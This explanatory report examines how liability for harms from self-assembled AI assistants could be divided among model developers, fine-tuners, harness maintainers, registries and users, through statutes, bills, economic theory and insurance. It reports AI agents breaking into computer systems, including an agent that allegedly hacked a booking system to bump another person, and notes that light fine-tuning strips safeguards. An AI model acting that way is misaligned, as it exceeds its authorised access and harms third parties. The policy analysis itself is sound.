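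A court will probably never decide whether Google was liable. In January, Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported an agreement "in principle" to settle this case and several others. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, lists Character.AI's two founders among the defendants likely to settle. Settlements can compensate families sooner than a trial, but they do not establish a rule for later cases.

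No court in Europe or the United States is known to have ruled on harm caused by an altered open-weight model. Any prediction of how courts would treat Nora's hobbyist therefore relies on statutes and on cases about other products.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers everyone in Nora's supply chain who worked on the AI, as well as Nora herself. In a California case, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could not use the defense that the agent had acted on its own.

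AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable, so a victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The hobbyist could therefore blame Nora's settings, and Nora could blame the fine-tune, but neither could use the assistant's autonomy as a defense.

### Liability bills in Congress

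A broader proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. The comparison fits a finished chatbot better than it fits Nora's assistant, which has no single maker.

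The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) addresses some of the difficulties of a divided supply chain. It would let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable for these defects, even if they had taken every possible care, unless a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. A developer whose model was already easy to subvert could therefore remain liable after a hobbyist had made it worse.

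The bill's definition of a developer includes people who substantially modify an AI system. It also treats a deployer as a developer if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Using the system as its developer intended would not count as modification or misuse. If the developer had not stated an intended use, courts would infer one from the target market and how the developer distributed the system. Inferring one could be difficult for a model that anyone can download and use for almost any purpose.

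One provision could be hard on assemblers. If a court cannot reach the developer, or the developer cannot pay, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. This would help victims when a company buys an AI system from an insolvent or foreign supplier. But if Nora counted as a deployer, she could have to pay for the faults of an anonymous hobbyist, and her right to recover the money from the hobbyist would be worth very little.

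The bill would also void contract terms that waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability, so some "as is" clauses might no longer be enforceable. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there. Read literally, this requirement could apply to a hobbyist abroad who uploads a fine-tuned model.

A second push began in September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several cases of their agents breaking into computer systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill on 29 September to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions,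 lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so leaving an agent's default settings in place would probably not qualify. A person who kept an agent running after learning that it had started attacking other computers would be much closer to reckless. The proposal also focuses on hacking, so it might cover the infected file that reached the teacher but not an assistant that deletes its owner's photographs.

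At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that companies should pay when their products cause serious damage. The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats called for mandatory safety standards. Roll Call also reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort and consumer protection law could already support claims against AI companies. Ohm warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent. He also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

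The hearing focused mainly on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This incident was easier to trace than anything in Nora's system because OpenAI had both developed and operated the agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed in California the day before the hearing. The suit seeks a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers without permission, but does not ask for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

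A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties include people who, like the teacher, were harmed by an AI they never chose to use. The same day, a senior Senate Democrat presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

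### The split in the European Parliament

In the EU, the argument is about lawsuits that the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have given people who sued over someone's fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

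Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal divided the European Parliament in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and wanted the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

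Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, opposed new rules, arguing that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. That is a reasonable argument against adding duties that developers must meet before any harm occurs. It is less persuasive on compensation, because the AI Act relies on fines and orders from regulators and gives victims no right to damages.

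Reviving the 2022 proposal might have helped Nora's client, because the proposal would have covered any loss that national law already compensates in fault-based claims, including some purely financial losses. The client would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The proposal's rules on evidence would have helped little, because they mainly concerned high-risk systems, which do not include an assistant that sorts invoices.

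## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Lawyers, economists and programmers have proposed several ways to close the gaps in these laws, which are easier to compare when applied to a single accident. Suppose a clinic asks Nora to translate a letter about a patient. The hobbyist's fine-tune she uses makes the model write warm, detailed prose, and her invoice skill tells the agent to search past correspondence before answering questions about bills. When another client asks why an invoice was late, the assistant explains that Nora had a difficult medical translation that week and names the patient and the diagnosis.

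With the original model, the same skill produces a short apology. Without the skill, the fine-tuned model never reads the clinic's letter. This is a compositional failure, and no attacker was involved. The patient has no contract with Nora or any of her seven suppliers.

### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to tell who is to blame for a failure. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). A program often contains modules that other groups wrote, and a reused model is already the work of many people, so the problem repeats at each step. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues consider it possible, though difficult, to trace the resulting harms to their source.

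Tracing would not settle the patient's case. On Nissenbaum's account, people are blameworthy when their faulty actions cause harm. A perfect log of the leak would show that the hobbyist, the skill's author and Nora all helped cause it, but it might not show that any of them did something wrong.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, add that people in a supply chain can usually see only one or two steps away, a limit they call the *accountability horizon*. The hobbyist knows which base model the fine-tune came from, but not which skills people will use with it. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against giving duties to the wrong party, and criticise an early draft of the EU AI Act that could have made a business customer responsible for the training and testing of a model it had no access to.

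Their supply chains consist mostly of hosted services, where each company keeps control of its own part and a few large cloud providers appear repeatedly. A regulator can put pressure on those providers. Nora's suppliers, by contrast, gave up control of their components when she downloaded them.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists often approach the question without asking who is to blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim for justice and the lowest total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. Under this approach, if any one of several people could have prevented an accident, the one who could have done so most cheaply should pay for it. This person is called the *least-cost avoider*, or cheapest cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that people would agree to the same arrangement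 if they could bargain in advance at no cost. Strangers can't do this, so courts have to decide who pays.

Under a related rule from the American judge Learned Hand, a person who skips a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the resulting loss.

Some invented figures show how this could work for the leak. Suppose 10,000 people run assistants like Nora's, and such leaks cause an average of €30 of harm per assistant each year, or €300,000 in total. If Nora checks ten messages a day for a minute each, 250 days a year, that takes about 42 hours and costs roughly €1,040 at €25 an hour.

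| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 users | Read every outgoing message carefully | €10.4 million | €270,000 |
| The original developer | Train the model to keep clients' details apart | €100,000 | €50,000, because fine-tuning may weaken it |
| The hobbyist | Test the fine-tune with 100 popular skills | €40,000 | €30,000 |
| The harness maintainers | Hold any message that quotes one client's files to another | €60,000 | €200,000 |

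Only the harness maintainers' precaution is worth its cost here. Different figures could change this result, but users have to repeat their precaution every day, while the maintainers can build theirs once for everyone. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes this argument about user error in general. It reaches the opposite conclusion about malice, because users can easily refrain from causing harm on purpose, while a designer has to anticipate an opponent who adapts.

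Nora can turn on approvals in a minute, but they would prevent the leak only if she read each message closely enough to notice the diagnosis, so she may not be the least-cost avoider. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) uses a test based on who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. Nora can change a setting, but she can't make that comparison well because she can't estimate how a particular fine-tune will behave with a particular skill.

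The test works best when one party could have prevented the accident alone, and it ignores whether that party can afford to pay. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, concludes more pessimistically from Cobbe and colleagues' work that it may be impossible to find out which parties caused an outcome.

### Liability for the original developer

The base model's developer is easier to find than a hobbyist and more likely to have money. Some writers want developers to be strictly liable, meaning liable for harm however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would apply the American rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, on the grounds that no precaution can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in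 AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

Schäfer and Schönenberger illustrate the economic argument with an activity worth 100 to the person doing it. Proper care costs 80 and the activity still causes 30 in damage, so society loses 10 overall. Under a negligence rule, a careful person owes no damages, gains 20 and continues. Under strict liability, the same person would have to pay 110 for care and damages, and would stop.

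The argument changes when most of the benefit goes to other people, as it does with a free model. Suppose a model is worth 100 to the world, but its developer receives only 10. Taking care costs the developer 5, and the model still causes 30 in harm. Releasing the model leaves society 65 better off. A careful developer gains 5 under negligence, but loses 25 under strict liability and would probably keep the model private. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists less open-source development among the possible drawbacks of strict liability.

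The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to others, but would make it easier to sue. A jury could hear a case without further proof that the developer was careless if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, or if the model clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan would also have courts compensate some economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour resembled serious human wrongdoing. This might help the patient, although a court could see the leak as an ordinary indiscretion.

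Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that governments need to regulate as well. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) also supports liability but objects to people who use it as an argument against regulation.

The hardest objection to making developers answer for later changes is that they can foresee these changes but can't prevent them. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can defeat even tamper-resistant training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Supporters of strict liability can reply that developers still chose to publish the weights, and would think harder about that choice if they had to pay for the harm. This is a good answer for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but a much weaker one for an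 8-billion-parameter model that drafts letters, since the developer could only be sure of avoiding liability by withholding something useful and mostly harmless.

Customers can also compromise hosted models by fine-tuning them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning one on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to do so. But a hosting company keeps control of its model, so it is reasonable to expect more of the company after release.

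If developers were strictly liable for foreseeable modifications, the patient would probably receive compensation. But the rule would do little to prevent the next leak, because the developer did not choose the fine-tune, the skill or the permissions.

### Direct duties for modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with people who modify models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law applies to software unless a statute provides otherwise, so the third option would still leave some people liable.

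The case for placing duties directly on modifiers is that they can undo the safeguards the law required of the original developer. A regulator with no power over modifiers would have to rely on the developer, who might be unable to fix the problem. Even a light duty, such as registration, would let governments see who is modifying models and what risks that creates.

Williams and colleagues worry about the number and variety of people this would cover. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Modifiers range from individuals to multinational companies, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Some would stop sharing their work, while others would ignore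 the rules, and regulators would struggle to find them. Modifiers may also be unable to tell that a safeguard has weakened.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for original developers. Governments would monitor actual harm and, only if necessary, regulate a small group of modifiers. However, many of the possible duties on original developers would be impractical for open models. When Williams and colleagues wrote, verifiable cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

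One proposal outlines a test for choosing which modifiers to regulate. The original model must already be regulated, and the modifier must either have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Modifiers who met the test would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control. Unlike the EU's compute threshold, this test could cover someone who removed a powerful model's refusals using little compute. It would exempt Nora's hobbyist, who altered a small model and had no reason to expect an unacceptable risk.

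In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), the law professor Bryan Choi proposes relying on ordinary tort law, with no immunity for people who share their work for free. Choi compares such immunity to an old, now discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares donated code to donated food and blood. Courts traditionally did not excuse donors for being charitable, and legislatures later added limited protections.

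A similar compromise could protect hobbyists who describe their training data and publish the results of a standard safety test, unless they hide a known fault. This would give them a reason to test without making them guarantee every possible use. In the patient's case, it would probably protect the hobbyist, since a standard test would not have included the invoice skill. Liability also has less effect on anonymous people and those with little money, because they expect to pay only part of the damage, if any.

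### Registries and marketplaces as chokepoints

Registries and marketplaces are far fewer than modifiers and much easier to find. A few redistributors also supply a large share of some kinds of model, so one decision by a registry can affect many users. Khawam (2026) argues similarly in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Casper and colleagues caution that such points are hard to identify because open-weight supply chains are complex.

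How much a site should answer for other people's work depends partly on how much it does with that work. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes a traditional distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is not liable for what its customers say over its lines, but a newspaper is liable for what it chooses to print. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because the court considered them Google's own statements. By analogy, ClawHub might answer for wrongly labeling a skill clean, but not for everything in the skill.

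If reviewing skills made a marketplace liable for them, it might stop reviewing them or block anything unusual. A narrower duty would avoid some of this. For example, the law could require sites to keep accurate records of where files came from, act on credible reports and warn people who had downloaded a dangerous file.

None of this would have prevented the leak. ClawHub hosted the skill and Hugging Face hosted the fine-tune, but neither site had both files, and neither file was dangerous alone. The sites could warn other users of the same pair after the first leak, but only if they knew what each user had installed. The harness could report this automatically, but that would take away some privacy from people who may have chosen a local assistant to keep their data to themselves.

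### Leaving responsibility with the assembler

Nora chose the combination, benefits from it and was the only person who could have tested it. She also decided to let the assistant write to clients without her approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the least-cost-avoider test to financial firms that use AI and concludes that the firm is usually better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law.

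That conclusion depends partly on the firm having a compliance team. Nora doesn't have one and may not know that the two components could interact. If she were strictly liable, she would have to compensate people for mistakes made by seven strangers, who would have little reason to be more careful. A duty to take reasonable care is fairer, but she might meet it and still overlook one sentence in a long email. In the EU, the patient might have a data protection claim against her anyway.

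Sometimes the user chooses only the goal. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Holding him responsible would be reasonable if he knew the agent might break in, but much less so if he expected it to join a waiting list.

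Amateur aviation shows how the law can hold an assembler responsible without leaving them to work alone. In the United States, people may build their own aircraft from plans or a kit if amateurs do more than half the work for education or recreation. The Federal Aviation Administration, or someone acting for it, inspects the finished aircraft before its first flight. The builder then normally tests it for 25 to 40 hours in an assigned area, without ordinary passengers. After that, the builder can take friends along but cannot charge for flights and must tell passengers that the aircraft is experimental.

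Under these rules, someone other than the builder examines the whole aircraft, and the early tests put few other people at risk. Nora could run a similar trial by having her assistant draft messages without sending them for a few weeks, starting with invented clients. An independent inspection would be harder to copy, because her assistant changes whenever it saves a note, while an aircraft's design usually changes little after inspection. Inspectors also could not visit every home computer that runs an agent.

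Inspection also does not remove every fault. The singer John Denver died in 1997 in an amateur-built aircraft he had bought second-hand. The builder had put the fuel selector behind the pilot's shoulder, where it was hard to reach, and investigators listed this among the factors in the crash. Nora's friend Sam would face a similar risk if he copied her setup, because he would depend on choices he did not make and might not notice.

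### Responsibility that follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert divides responsibility by what each party can decide. Model developers answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars and drivers need licences. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable for a later crash. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

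This approach does not ask people to prevent what they could not have changed, and it gives everyone a reason to do their own part well. Before an accident, it also works better than searching for one responsible party, since several people may each need to take a modest precaution.

It is harder to apply to the leak. The developer tested the model, the registry delivered the right file and Nora did not misuse anything. That leaves the decision about whether an assistant could write to clients without approval, which belongs to Buytaert's product builder. If Nora takes on that role, she has to answer for much more than deliberate misuse. If OpenClaw's maintainers take it on, people who give away a program become responsible for permissions on computers they cannot see. The maintainers control the defaults and could reasonably answer for them, but Nora should answer for a warning she read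 and dismissed.

Dividing responsibility could also leave the patient without full compensation. If a court held four parties equally responsible and two were anonymous, the patient might recover only half of the loss. Letting the patient claim the full amount from any one of them would avoid this, but Nora might then have to pay the hobbyist's share even though she had no control over the fine-tuning.

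Jotwell suggests market-share liability as one possible model. Courts have used it when several companies sold the same harmful product and the victim could not tell whose product had caused the injury. Each company paid in proportion to its sales. Nora's suppliers made different things and sold none of them, so a court would have no obvious way to calculate their shares.

### The missing integrator

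Ordinary software also depends on unpaid work, but the public usually gets the volunteers' code through a company's products. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool maintained by volunteers and used in thousands of products. The volunteers fixed the tool, and companies then had to find it in their products and send updates to customers, most of whom did not need to know that Log4j existed.

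Such a company, called a *commercial integrator*, has an incentive to check the volunteers' work because its customers will complain, leave or sue if the product fails. When users assemble their own systems, there is no integrator, and nobody automatically takes over its work.

| The integrator's job | In a finished product | In Nora's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing components | The company | Nora, often from download counts and reviews |
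| Testing the combination | The company | Nobody, unless Nora does it |
| Tracking flaws and sending updates | The company | Separate suppliers, with no shared list |
| Dealing with complaints from the public | The company | Nora |
| Paying compensation | The company or its insurer | Nora, if she is liable and has the money |

Someone could do the technical jobs without selling anything. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, contains tens of thousands of software packages by different authors. Before each major release, its maintainers limit changes for several months while they fix problems, including conflicts between packages. A similar project could test a model, a harness and skills together, publish them as a fixed set and release updates for the whole set.

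Nora would probably be safer with such a bundle, and the testers might have found the leak if they had tried the invoice skill with letters from several clients. But they could not test her memory or anything she added later. A volunteer project would also have little money to compensate the patient. A company that sold the bundle could pay, but it would have the legal duties of a manufacturer, so it might leave out the less predictable components that attract people to assembling their own systems.

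### Insurance and compensation funds

With insurance, the party that pays for harm need not be the one that should have prevented it. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. Countries already have similar arrangements for cars. In the United Kingdom, the insurance industry funds the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An anonymous hobbyist resembles an untraced driver, although the driver has usually done something wrong and the hobbyist may not have.

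A fund would serve the patient better than any of the other proposals. The patient would have to prove only the leak and the resulting harm, without identifying the faulty component. But the fund would have to cover distress and loss of privacy, which are difficult to value and which many liability rules exclude or restrict.

It would also be hard to decide who should pay into the fund. Motor insurance works because governments register cars and make it an offence to drive without cover. Nobody keeps a register of self-assembled assistants. Governments could charge companies that develop models, run registries or sell the necessary hardware, but those companies would then pay for risks that other people create. Volunteers and users would pay nothing directly and have no financial reason to be careful, unless the fund could recover money from people who had acted recklessly.

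Private insurers could encourage care by charging less to people who turn on approvals and use a tested bundle. However, companies that promise to cover AI-related losses sometimes exclude combinations of products or services. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) discusses OpenAI's promise to protect customers against copyright claims, which does not apply if the customer combined the output with products or services that OpenAI did not provide. Deciding whether such an exclusion applies can require reconstructing in detail what the user and each tool did. An insurer with a similar exclusion would refuse to cover most of what Nora's assistant does.

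A public fund could accept those claims and require each one to include a list of components. If several patients reported similar leaks, the fund could identify the fine-tune and skill their assistants had in common and warn the harness maintainers. None of Nora's suppliers currently has enough information to do this.
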